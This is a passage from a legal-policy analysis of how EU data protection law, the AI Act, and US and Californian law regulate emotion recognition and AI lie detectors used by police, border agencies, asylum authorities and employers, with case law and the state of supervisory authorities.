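Article 10 of the Directive allows police to process sensitive data only where this is "strictly necessary" and they have appropriate safeguards. National or EU law must also authorise the processing, unless it protects someone's vital interests or the person has obviously made the data public. Kolman argues that people do not make their emotions public merely by entering a building with cameras, unless they realise that their emotions will be processed.

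The Court of Justice explained strict necessity in *Comdribus* (C-371/24) on 19 March 2026. Paris police had detained a climate activist, known as HW, for organising a demonstration without notice. HW refused to give fingerprints or be photographed. A criminal court acquitted HW over the demonstration but imposed a €300 fine for the refusal. In its case-law digest, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) summarises three findings:

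- Police may not systematically collect biometric data from everyone they reasonably suspect of a crime. National law must define the purposes precisely, and the police must assess in each case whether collection is strictly necessary.
- The police must give reasons each time. These can be brief, but a later court review cannot make up for their absence.
- A state may punish someone for refusing, even without a prosecution for the original offence, if the collection was strictly necessary and the penalty is proportionate.

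The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-371/24 / Judgment* (2026) reproduces the Court's explanation that people need the reasons in order to seek a remedy. An earlier ruling in a Czech case was more favourable to the police, accepting that national law may let them collect biometric and genetic data from crime suspects, according to Biometric Update's *EU police can store biometrics with no time limit*. Under *Comdribus*, such a law does not remove the need to assess each case.

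The judgment is about fingerprints and photographs, which police use to identify people. EDRi's *Climate justice action repression vs EU data protection law* describes Article 10 as covering biometric data "used for unique identification". An emotion score that identifies nobody and reveals no protected trait would have to meet only the ordinary necessity test.

Where Article 10 does apply, *Comdribus* would make routine emotion recognition very difficult. Police scanning a station could not give individual reasons for analysing thousands of passers-by. In an interrogation, "the suspect may be lying" would not be a sufficient reason either, because it is true of almost every suspect. A state could punish a suspect for refusing the analysis only if the analysis was strictly necessary, which is easier to show for fingerprints because they can be compared with a known sample.

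### When a score becomes a decision

Article 11 of the Directive prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise exceptions but must give the person at least a right to human intervention. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 24 of Regulation 2018/1725 set similar limits on automated decisions.

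Kolman points out that emotion recognition often involves no automated decision, and agencies would say that an officer decides. The Court of Justice weakened that defence in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, a credibility score could be an automated decision if guards turned away nearly everyone who scored badly. A score that led only to a five-minute document check would probably not affect anyone significantly enough to count.

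The Court has also restricted the automated screening of air passengers' booking records. In a 2022 judgment that Rinaldi and Teo discuss, it rejected self-learning systems that could change how they assess passengers. The Court relied on a directive that requires criteria to be set in advance, so the ruling does not directly apply to emotion recognition. Even if it did, a vendor could meet that requirement by freezing its model before selling it. But the Court was also concerned that it might be impossible to explain why an opaque system had flagged a passenger, and that concern also applies to a frozen neural network like Silent Talker.

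Data protection law also requires data to be accurate, a requirement that is hard to apply to emotions. Kolman cites the argument that a label can be correct according to the theory built into the software even though the theory itself is wrong. The Directive partly addresses this problem by requiring police to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible. A police file should therefore not record that a suspect lied just because a program gave a high deception score.

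### What a case about inkblots means for credibility scores

The Court of Justice has not ruled on AI credibility scores, but it has ruled on psychological tests with a similar purpose. In April 2015 a Nigerian man, known as F, applied for asylum in Hungary because he feared persecution for being gay. The authorities found no contradictions in his account but rejected his application because a psychologist's report had not confirmed his sexual orientation. According to charter.humanrights.at, the tests included the Rorschach inkblots and drawing a person in the rain.

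In January 2018 the Court decided in case C-473/16 that authorities may commission expert reports on asylum seekers, but may not treat them as binding or base a decision solely on them. It then ruled out this kind of report altogether. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-473/16 / Judgment* (2018) shows that the ruling covers the "preparation and use" of the report, so the report would have been unlawful even if the authorities had given it little weight.

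The Court of Justice of the European Union's *An asylum seeker may not be subjected to a psychological test* (2018) gives the reasons for the ruling in the case of F, an asylum seeker. An asylum seeker's consent is not necessarily free, because a refusal may count against the application. The tests intruded on the most intimate parts of F's life, and their reliability was "at best, only limited". They were also unnecessary, because trained staff could assess whether his statements were consistent and plausible.

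Most of this also applies to AI credibility scores. An asylum seeker would find it as hard to refuse a camera as an inkblot test, and the officer could still assess the account without the score. The Court also said that such a report must rest on methods that are reliable by international scientific standards. iBorderCtrl's lie detector would struggle to meet that requirement on its published results.

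The precedent is strongest for claims based on sexual orientation or religion, and persuasive but untested for others. A government could argue that sexual orientation is unusually private, and that checking whether someone has named the right home village is much less intrusive. That difference is real, and it makes it less certain that the precedent would apply. But asylum interviews often cover torture or rape, and software that analysed a person's involuntary reactions to those questions would also be very intrusive.

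In mid-2026, new EU asylum regulations replaced the directive at issue in F's case. The Court also relied on the right to private life in Article 7 of the Charter, which has not changed, so its reasoning should still hold.

### Individual assessment and the rule against return

EU law requires authorities to assess each asylum application individually, considering conditions in the country of origin and the applicant's statements, documents and personal circumstances. A credibility score is instead based on how the applicant's reactions compare with patterns in other people's data. Rinaldi and Teo argue more generally that algorithmic profiles describe groups even when officials apply them to individuals.

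Human experts also compare people with groups, for instance when a doctor judges whether scars fit an account of torture. But unlike a system that gives only a score, the doctor can explain why these particular scars fit this account, and the applicant's lawyer can challenge the explanation.

Mistakes matter most because they could lead a state to breach *non-refoulement*, the rule against returning refugees to countries where they face persecution. The Refugee Convention has an exception for people who endanger the host country, but Rinaldi and Teo note that using this exception requires an individual assessment. They also criticise the AI Act for putting asylum seekers and ordinary visitors in the same risk category, although states owe asylum seekers more protection.

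The statistics can be deceptively good in asylum cases. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 applicants are truthful and 300 are not, and that a tool is right 75% of the time for both groups. It flags 225 untruthful applicants and 175 truthful ones, so 56% of its flags are correct, compared with 0.3% in the earlier example of ordinary travellers. But if officials relied on the flags, they could send many of those 175 people back to danger. The rule against return makes the state responsible for the outcome, whatever tool its officials used, but it does not ban credibility software as such.

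### Silence and lie detectors in police interviews

Suspects have a right to remain silent. The European Court of Human Rights derives it from the right to a fair trial, and Directive 2016/343 guarantees it in every member state except Denmark and Ireland. The right does not stop police from lawfully taking evidence that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood or a voice sample.

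A court should treat the use of emotion recognition on a silent suspect as a threat to the right to silence, but no European court seems to have decided the point. If an officer reads out a list of addresses and the software reports fear at the third one, the police have obtained something very close to the answer that the suspect refused to give. A police force could argue that a facial movement is like a voice sample, because the camera only records what is there. That comparison is weak because a voice sample helps to identify a speaker whatever the words are, whereas emotion recognition interprets a reaction to a particular question.

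Whether a lie detector result can be used at trial depends mainly on national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1998 that the polygraph was wholly unsuitable as evidence, although a voluntary test did not violate human dignity. Belgium has regulated police polygraphs by statute since 2020. The statute requires the person's consent and allows the results to be used only to support other evidence. Poland also requires consent.

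These consent rules work partly because a polygraph needs sensors on the body, so the suspect knows about the test. A camera can analyse a suspect who has not consented. Excluding the result from the trial would not solve this, because police could already have used it to decide which answers to probe or which house to search.

### Does reading emotions violate freedom of thought?

Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may restrict how people manifest their beliefs, but may not interfere with the thoughts themselves. Rinaldi and Teo want courts to apply this absolute protection to software that infers intentions from a face or voice. They rely on *Sinan Işık v Turkey* (2010), in which the European Court of Human Rights recognised a right not to disclose one's religion.

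The argument has two difficulties. First, the Court has said that Article 9 protects views with "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion, and importance", and a moment of fear is not a view. Second, Rinaldi and Teo write that AI can infer mental processes with growing precision, but the evidence for emotion recognition falls well short of that, and a system that cannot read thoughts does not reveal them.

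The argument from freedom of thought is stronger when it focuses on punishment. Rinaldi and Teo cite the lawyer Susie Alegre, who divides freedom of thought into three rights: not to reveal one's thoughts, not to have them manipulated and not to be penalised for them. If border guards detain a traveller because software has inferred a wish to commit a crime, they penalise the traveller for a supposed thought, even if the software is wrong. Judges may still hesitate to accept this argument, because an absolute right would allow no exception, even for a bomb threat, and might also limit what officers can infer from a nervous face.

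The right to private life in Article 8 is a more promising basis for a claim because it lets a court weigh the intrusion against the security benefit. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the Court found that Russia's use of facial recognition against a peaceful protester violated both this right and the right to freedom of expression.

Rinaldi and Teo also note that all of these claims are hard to bring in practice, because people can challenge a score only if they know that it exists and how the system produced it, and border agencies have security reasons to keep both secret. The right of access under data protection law, which The Intercept's reporter used, can help, but the Law Enforcement Directive lets states restrict it where disclosure could harm an investigation.

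### Can one country ban it?

A member state can probably stop its own police and border guards from using emotion recognition, but a ban on selling it to them would be much riskier. Recital 1 of the AI Act rules out further national restrictions unless the Act explicitly authorises them. The Act does so for remote biometric identification but not for police use of emotion recognition, so a court could conclude that it leaves no room for stricter national rules. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace analysis suggests EU AI Act could curtail biometrics regulation* reports a warning, based on the draft Act, that such harmonisation could even weaken existing national protection.

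The case that a member state may ban emotion recognition is stronger when the ban covers only the state's own officers. The wording of Annex III assumes that national law may forbid the uses it lists. Article 1(3) of the Law Enforcement Directive also lets member states adopt stronger safeguards than those in the Directive. Police need a legal basis to process personal data, so a parliament could achieve much the same result as a ban by not providing one.

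There is no widely known national law that specifically bans police or border agencies from using emotion recognition. France came close to an indirect ban in its 2023 law for the Paris Olympics. The law let police test software that looked for certain events in camera footage, but it prohibited facial recognition and the processing of biometric data. If "biometric data" has the same meaning there as in the GDPR, the prohibition might not cover software that scores the moods of people it cannot identify. But the government also had to list the permitted events by decree, and its list included abandoned objects, fires and people falling, but not emotions.

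## Who supervises police and border use, and what have they done?

Under the AI Act, data protection authorities or equally independent bodies must supervise police, migration and border systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises Frontex and other EU agencies. Many of the national supervisors were not yet in place in mid-2026, almost a year after the deadline for appointing them. The best-documented cases on emotion recognition come from data protection law and concern a bank and a city council, not a police force or border agency.

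### Who is responsible

Article 74(8) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, requires each member state to choose a body to supervise emotion recognition used for law enforcement or border management, and the lie detectors in points 6 and 7 of Annex III. The state must choose either its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive. Such a body takes no instructions from anyone, has its own staff and budget, and needs members with suitable skills, particularly in data protection.

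Article 74(8) applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably doesn't cover the ban on emotion recognition at work. If a police force made its officers wear stress-monitoring wristbands, a complaint might go to the country's general market surveillance authority, while the data protection authority dealt with the same force's interrogation software.

Germany has departed from the data protection model. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), which regulates telecoms, energy and railways, announced on 29 July that it had become the country's market surveillance authority under a law that took effect that day. The government's bill, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundestag, 2026), put police, border and asylum systems under a separate chamber inside the agency, whose three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents.

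In a statement to the Bundestag, Sombetzki (2026) argued for involving data protection authorities instead, because supervising the state requires independence and expertise. Article 74(8) also allows other bodies to supervise these areas if they are independent enough. One expert therefore overstated the rule when telling the Science Media Center that the chamber might breach EU law because the Act assigns these areas to data protection authorities.

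It is unclear whether the chamber is independent enough. Under the bill, it neither seeks nor accepts instructions, and staff working for it answer only to its members. But its three members also run the rest of an agency that the digital ministry partly supervises. In 2010 the Court of Justice held that Germany had violated the requirement of "complete independence" by putting data protection authorities under state oversight. A court could find that the chamber avoids this problem or that it repeats it.

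The chamber also does not supervise the public bodies of Germany's 16 states, which employ most of the country's police. State law determines who supervises those bodies. The chamber mainly matters for federal bodies, such as the asylum office and the Federal Police, who check passports at most large airports.

### How many authorities are ready?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess products. Many missed the deadline, and 31 organisations complained in a letter published by epicenter.works that almost no member state had met its obligations. In March 2026, the Commission's list had national contact points for eight of the 27 member states, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page showed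 three of the eight as still awaiting a final national decision.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found on 17 June 2026 that nine member states had appointed both kinds of authority, 12 had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had appointed neither. Germany's law has since moved it from the second group to the first, which would bring the first group to ten if nothing else had changed. Poland's lower house had also passed its law by then, so the number may well be higher now.

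*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a later survey, listed 72 regulatory bodies in 30 European countries, including 41 market surveillance authorities. But we can't tell from the total how many countries have finished naming theirs, because one country can have many such bodies (Ireland named 15).

Even the nine countries may not be ready to supervise police. Denmark is one of them, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the government had still not decided who would supervise the transparency rules. A bill to settle this had lapsed because of the March election. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said people who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The transparency rules also include the duty to tell people about emotion recognition, so a traveller at Copenhagen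 airport who saw no notice would probably have had the same difficulty.

Hungary, another of the nine, appointed a government minister as its market surveillance authority. A minister could hardly satisfy Article 74(8), so Hungary would need a different authority for police and border systems. The Future of Life Institute names a data protection authority as a market surveillance authority in only two of the nine, Denmark and Malta, though it doesn't list every body in countries that divided the work among many.

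There seems to be no EU-wide count of authorities with enough money and staff for this work. But Germany estimated in its bill that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 33.2 specialist posts for all its AI Act tasks, of which police and border systems are a small part. On 1 January 2026, the agency had the equivalent of 34.18 full-time staff supervising the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms combined, according to a government answer published by the Bundestag.

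The bill also set aside about €1.03 million a year for the federal data protection commissioner and €1.48 million for ZITiS, an agency that develops technology for the security services. The amendments in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) require the government to evaluate the new structure within 18 months. That deadline falls in late January 2028, eight weeks after the delayed high-risk rules start, so the first evaluation will cover almost no enforcement of those rules against police.

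### What inspectors may see

On paper, the supervisors have strong powers. They can demand a provider's documents and data sets, and in some cases its source code.

Article 78 of the AI Act restricts supervisors' access to security agencies' technical documentation. If a police, immigration or asylum authority develops its own system, the documentation must stay on its premises, although the supervisor can demand immediate access or a copy. This rule doesn't apply to a product the agency bought, since the vendor then holds the documentation. Security clearance is a more practical obstacle, because only inspectors with the right clearance may read what the agency holds, and a small supervisory authority might have very few of them.

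Article 78 also bars supervisors from exchanging sensitive operational data with each other, and it requires them to consult the agency before disclosing confidential information that could endanger public or national security. If two countries' border forces bought the same lie detector and one supervisor found that it often misjudged Arabic speakers, that supervisor could warn its counterpart about the product but probably couldn't send the interview records that proved the problem.

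Germany's bill has another exception for confidential sources and classified material. The supervisor normally may not collect such data from a public body, but may do so in an individual case if its work requires it. This is a sensible compromise if the supervisor decides what its work requires, but an inspection could take months if the police can dispute that each time.

### Fines that may not apply to the state

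Data protection law, like Article 99(8) of the AI Act, lets each member state decide whether to fine its public authorities. Two cases from 2021 involved police officers who had used Clearview AI, a facial recognition service built on images scraped from the internet. Sweden's data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor, roughly €250,000. In Finland, where the law exempts public authorities from such fines, the police received a reprimand.

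There are reasonable arguments for exempting the state from fines. A fine on a police force moves taxpayers' money from one public budget to another, and the people who chose the software don't pay it. An order to stop using the system may hurt the agency more. The company that sold the system can still be fined, unless the agency built it itself. But a fine attracts attention and leaves a minister to explain it to parliament, which a reprimand often doesn't.

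Article 100 caps fines on EU agencies at €1.5 million, about 0.15% of Frontex's annual budget of around €1 billion. Fines go into the EU's general budget, which also finances most of Frontex, and they must not disrupt the agency's work.

In Germany, a supervisor that finds a breach by a public body must also inform the ministry or office above that body and give it a chance to comment before the supervisor acts. The bill lets the supervisor act without waiting for comments in urgent cases, unless the public body is a law enforcement authority. The supervisor could therefore act faster against a shop than against a police force with the same dangerous system.

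### One traveller's complaint

Suppose a Brazilian woman lands in Frankfurt in January 2028, after the high-risk rules have started to apply. A federal police officer questions her about her trip while a camera films her face, then refuses her entry. She suspects that software scored her credibility.

She first has to find out whether emotion recognition was used on her. She saw no notice, but that could mean that there was no system, that the police broke the duty to inform her, or that they were relying on the exception for criminal investigations. The register of police and border systems is not public. EU rules require the officer to give her a standard form with the reasons for the refusal, but the form has boxes for reasons like a missing visa or an unproven purpose of stay, and no box for a bad score.

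Back in São Paulo, she complains to the Bundesnetzagentur, the central complaints office. If a state police force had questioned her, the agency would forward the complaint to that state's supervisor and tell her so. Because federal police questioned her, the complaint goes to the three-member chamber. The committee's amendments require an accessible and user-friendly system for complaints that are "sufficiently precise" and properly substantiated. Her complaint might stall because she can't name the product, the vendor or the score.

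If the chamber takes it up, it can ask the police whether they used such a system. It can also inspect the logs, unless the police have already deleted them, which they may do after six months. The chamber could then find that the police broke the law and order them to fix the problem, without telling her much.

Article 85 of the Act lets anyone complain, and the European Commission calls complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement. But the supervisor only has to take a complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. The Act gives the complainant no right to an investigation, a decision or a deadline, and no specific right to sue if the supervisor does nothing. Even if the supervisor found a breach, that would not reverse a refusal of entry.

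She would do better to start with data protection law. Because this was an ordinary entry check, the GDPR lets her ask the police for her data, as The Intercept's reporter did, though they can sometimes refuse on security grounds. The score would give her the evidence that her AI Act complaint lacked. If the police don't send it, she can complain to the federal data protection commissioner, who must tell her about the complaint's progress or outcome within three months. She can go to court if the commissioner ignores her, and the Court of Justice held in 2023 that courts must be able to review a data protection authority's decision in full.

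She can also appeal directly against the refusal of entry. She would need a German lawyer, and appealing doesn't let her into the country in the meantime, but a judge could order the police to explain what they relied on. Only this option could overturn the refusal, but it is probably too expensive for many people who have lost a holiday rather than an asylum claim.

### The Hungarian bank and other cases

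The best-known European decision on emotion recognition came from Hungary's data protection authority, NAIH, in February 2022. Budapest Bank had used software to analyse recordings of customer service calls for keywords and signs of emotion. The software ranked the calls so that staff could decide which dissatisfied customers to phone back.

The bank relied on its legitimate interests, such as keeping customers and improving its service. NAIH found that the bank had not properly weighed these against customers' rights, although the bank's own assessment had identified the processing as high-risk. Customers didn't know about the analysis, so they couldn't object to it. NAIH fined the bank 250 million forints (roughly €670,000) and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in the calls.

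NAIH reached this result while treating the emotion scores as ordinary personal data. It didn't need to prove that the software was inaccurate or rely on a ban. A supervisor could challenge secret emotion scoring at a border on similar grounds, since a border force must also have a legal basis and normally has to inform people. That case would be harder, because a border force, as a public authority, would rely on a task laid down in law instead of legitimate interests, and it could cite security reasons for not informing people.

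The case closest to policing comes from Trento, where Italy's data protection authority fined the city €50,000 in January 2024 over two EU-funded research projects and ordered it to delete the data. One project analysed video and sound from the streets to detect threats to public safety. The other collected hateful online messages, looked for negative emotions in them and was meant to produce information for the police. Because this second project analysed text, it would probably not count as emotion recognition under the AI Act. The fine still shows that research funding does not exempt a public body from data protection law.

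No fine under Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act is widely known, nor is any action against a police or border agency for using emotion recognition, though authorities don't always announce investigations. The lack of well-known cases is weak evidence that employers and agencies obey the law, because many countries had no authority in place to open a case for much of the period since August 2025, and the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

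The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* page follows the European Commission in treating the workplace ban as covering intentions as well as emotions. Employers in Germany therefore can't count on a lenient interpretation, although the regulator could change its mind after a court ruling.

### Reasons to expect more from supervisors

Data protection authorities can already enter a police force's premises, demand its records and, in most countries, order it to stop processing data, without waiting for the AI Act. The Swedish and Finnish authorities used existing powers in their Clearview cases. An authority that suspected a police force of scoring suspects' emotions could open an investigation now.

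Article 77 also lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and equality bodies, request documents that the Act requires if they need them for their work. All 27 member states have named these bodies, so they are much further along here than with the market surveillance authorities. The number ranges from one in Latvia and Hungary to 20 in Germany, Belgium and Spain. Hungary's only such body is NAIH, so the authority that fined the bank can at least request the documents on police systems, even if a minister enforces the Act.

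If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system violated fundamental rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. This may be their most useful power, because an equality body that suspected a border lie detector of misjudging certain nationalities could get it tested on people from those countries without waiting for a traveller to discover their score. But the body would first need to know that the system existed, and there will be few documents to request before December 2027.

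The EDPS has also acted against security agencies. In January 2022 it ordered Europol to delete data about people with no established link to crime. It later reprimanded Frontex for how it sent Europol information from interviews with migrants. Neither case involved emotion recognition, but the EDPS has examined how Frontex uses its interviews, so it is well placed to notice if someone adds a credibility score to them.

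The EDPS had less success in the Europol case. Within months of its order, the EU's legislators changed Europol's rules so that the agency could keep much of the data the order covered.

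## How do the United States and the United Kingdom treat it?

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general AI act or a national ban on emotion recognition. In the US, federal agencies follow a White House memo, private employers must obey a 1988 law on lie detectors, and some states have their own rules. From 1 January 2027, California is due to ban AI that infers workers' emotions. The UK relies mainly on data protection law, though its government has asked whether a planned law on police facial recognition should also cover tools that infer emotions.

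### Two White House memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its first binding set was memo M-24-10 of March 2024, titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. An appendix listed uses that OMB presumed to be "rights-impacting", including "detecting or measuring emotions, thought, impairment, or deception in humans". This entry was broader than the AI Act's definition because it did not mention biometric data, so it would also have covered software that looked for signs of deception in a visa applicant's written answers.

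The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its list of presumed "high-impact" uses keeps many of the old entries, such as biometric identification and social media monitoring by law enforcement, but has no entry for emotions or deception.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
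|---|---|---|
| Emotion and deception tools | Presumed rights-impacting | Not on the list |
| How much the AI must matter for the presumption to apply | It controls or significantly influences the outcome | It is a principal basis for the decision |
| Telling people about an adverse decision | Required, with exceptions | No general duty |
| Choosing a human instead | Where practicable, but not in criminal investigations | Only in pilots, when possible |
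| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Deadline for agencies | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The 2024 memo also required agencies to test rights-impacting tools for differences between demographic groups under real conditions. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the tool for decisions. The 2025 memo says much less about discrimination, but it still requires testing before use, an impact assessment and monitoring, and an agency must stop using a high-impact tool that does not comply.

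The 2025 list no longer mentions emotion or deception, but its other entries still cover some of these tools. It includes risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry or asylum, so OMB would presume a credibility score to be high-impact if it were a principal basis for such an assessment. It also includes risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement. The change matters more for tools that fit no other entry. If the TSA bought software that picked out agitated passengers, as SPOT's officers once did by eye, its parent department would have to decide for itself whether extra screening significantly affected passengers' rights. Under the 2024 memo, the department would have had to justify treating the software as harmless.

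Much therefore depends on the words "principal basis". OPM, the federal personnel office, interprets them for recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. In its view, AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. Human oversight alone is not enough. A border officer could hardly meet this test with a score from a neural network, because the officer would have no logic to evaluate. But a department could adopt a looser reading, and no outside regulator would check it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission looks at the product's intended purpose and disregards the officer's role.

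Pilot projects are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer approves them. People should be able to opt out "when possible". A kiosk trial like AVATAR's could probably qualify for the exemption. In the EU, the developer of a similar trial would need approval from a market surveillance authority, although that rule does not yet clearly apply.

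The chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements if meeting them would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and normally publish a summary. The agency therefore supervises itself, which on paper is weaker than the AI Act's arrangement. However, federal agencies have had to follow the current practices since April 2026, 20 months before the EU's high-risk rules begin.

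OMB changed its rules on buying AI at the same time. According to the law firm HWG (2025), the earlier policy set minimum contract requirements for biometric systems, while the new one refers only generally to privacy law.

Neither memo binds state or local police, who do most American policing. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, criticised the 2024 memo for not protecting people from state agencies that receive federal money.

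### Intelligence and national security

Both memos exclude AI that is part of a "national security system". Federal law defines these systems by their function, and includes those whose function involves intelligence activities. This need not be the system's only function, whereas the AI Act exempts only uses "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The public comments on the 2024 memo included the objection that agencies could exempt systems with only a trivial national security purpose (OMB, 2024).

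Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the 2025 memo's rules on high-impact AI, even for systems that are not national security systems. The homeland security department's intelligence office is one of these agencies, but the department's border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), is not. The rules could therefore bind CBP but not the intelligence office.

The US briefly went further than the EU here. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security that prohibited agencies from inferring a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason such as supporting the health of consenting government staff. The exception was so vague that an agency could argue, for example, that catching a spy was a justified reason. It is unclear how much of the framework survives under the current administration.

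### What homeland security discloses

Each federal agency, apart from the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, must publish a list of its AI uses at least once a year. Earlier lists from the Department of Homeland Security included an ordinary customer research tool that assigned sentiments to text answers in the immigration service's surveys.

A more controversial tool is Fivecast ONYX, which searches social media. In 2023, 404 Media reported that CBP had bought it and that its vendor advertised it as able to detect "sentiment and emotion" in posts. The AI Act would probably not treat it as emotion recognition, because it analyses text. The department is not widely known to make routine use of any tool that reads emotions from faces or voices.

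The lists are useful, but they depend on how agencies describe their software. OMB's list no longer has an entry for emotion tools, so an agency that buys a general social media product has less reason to mention that the product also rates emotions. Axios' *DHS crashes into Trump's AI in government roadmap* (2025) quotes Cody Venzke of the ACLU, who had seen no testing or reporting on DHS's plans to screen immigrants' social media. He spoke in April 2025, a year before agencies had to document the memo's safeguards, so his account does not show a breach.

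### Lie detectors at work

Congress restricted lie detectors long before anyone sold AI versions. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or asking workers or job applicants to take a lie detector test, or from acting on the result. The government can fine employers that break the law, and workers can sue.

The Act's definition of a lie detector covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any similar "mechanical or electrical" device used to give an opinion on someone's honesty. A camera with software that detects deception would probably qualify. Software that only labels a worker as angry would not qualify unless the employer used the label to judge honesty.

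Some exceptions apply to private employers, for example when they investigate a theft or when security firms hire certain guards. But these exceptions allow only polygraphs, which the Act defines as instruments that record breathing, heart activity and skin conductance. An airport security firm might therefore be able to give an applicant a traditional polygraph test but not an AI test based on facial movements, which is one of the few cases where American law is stricter on the newer technology.

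A job applicant in Massachusetts sued the pharmacy chain CVS under a similar state law, alleging that AI software had analysed his facial expressions in a video interview to help assess his integrity. A federal judge let the claim proceed in 2024, but the parties later settled, so there was no final ruling on whether such software is a lie detector.

The 1988 Act exempts federal, state and local government as employers, so American border officers have less protection from lie detectors than supermarket workers. A separate law requires CBP to give polygraph tests to applicants for law enforcement jobs. Kristi Noem, as homeland security secretary, also ordered a department-wide polygraph programme for vetting staff, according to *DHS Secretary Kristi Noem’s Anti-Leak Polygraph Directive Disclosed* on the campaign site AntiPolygraph.org. The order was partly a response to leaks about immigration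 enforcement.

The Act doesn't protect customers, travellers or suspects. California's penal code partly fills this gap by requiring a person's written consent before anyone analyses stress in their voice to judge whether they are telling the truth, but it exempts police officers on duty.

Suspects in the United States may have some constitutional protection against emotion recognition during interrogation. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court allowed police to take a blood sample without consent, but it remarked that a lie detector test might extract testimony, which the Constitution lets a suspect refuse to give. The remark was not part of the decision, but it fits emotion recognition in an interrogation well because the software would use a camera to measure the same kind of bodily reaction to questioning.

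### The Moratorium Act

A bill in Congress would go much further than the memos. Five Democrats reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on 25 September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, reports that the bill would ban federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make some grants to states conditional on similar bans. The grant condition would address the ACLU's complaint about state police. Agencies could use such a system only if Congress explicitly authorised it, according to Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*.

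The bill probably covers emotion recognition, despite its title. Earlier versions defined facial recognition to include logging features of a person's face, head or body to infer emotion, and the new bill would do the same if it kept those words. A separate bill in the US House of Representatives uses similar language for characteristics observed from a distance, such as gait. These definitions cover software even if it does not identify anyone. Like the AI Act, they would exclude software that infers emotions from written text.

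The bill is unlikely to become law soon. *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023) lists Senators Sanders, Warren and Wyden among the sponsors of an earlier version, which failed despite their support. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### California's ban at work

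California has enacted the closest American equivalent to the EU's workplace ban. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several AI bills for workers, including a ban on using AI to predict workers' emotional states (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

The California Legislature's *AB 1883* (2026) prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data. It sets no start date, but California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, as the law firm Wiley notes in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, so the ban should start on 1 January 2027.

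Unlike the EU's ban, this one covers tools that collect employees' communications as well as their biometrics. A call centre that transcribed its agents' calls and ran sentiment analysis on what the agents said would probably break Californian law but not the AI Act. AB 1883 therefore avoids much of the problem that Horiuchi identifies in rules based on biometric data.

The law is narrower in other ways. It defines an employee as a person employed by an employer, so it does not seem to protect job applicants, whom the EU ban does protect according to the European Commission. It also doesn't stop vendors from selling the tools, and it mentions emotional states but not intentions. Software that predicted from a worker's movements that she was about to resign, without estimating her emotions, would probably be legal.

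Nicolle Pillion's case shows how hard it may be to draw the boundary. She answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), she says that software meant to score her empathy caused her problems because she has a hoarse voice. A score for how much she cares about patients sounds like an inference about her emotions, but her employer could answer that it measures how well she performs a task, whatever she feels.

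The law is also unclear about safety tools. Employers may keep using surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise" if the tools do not infer emotions or collect neural data, but an employer could read that condition as not applying to safety tools, which would allow emotion recognition whenever the purpose is safety. *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace* (Rosanes, 2026) reads the law more strictly, as protecting only safety tools that neither infer emotions nor collect neural data.

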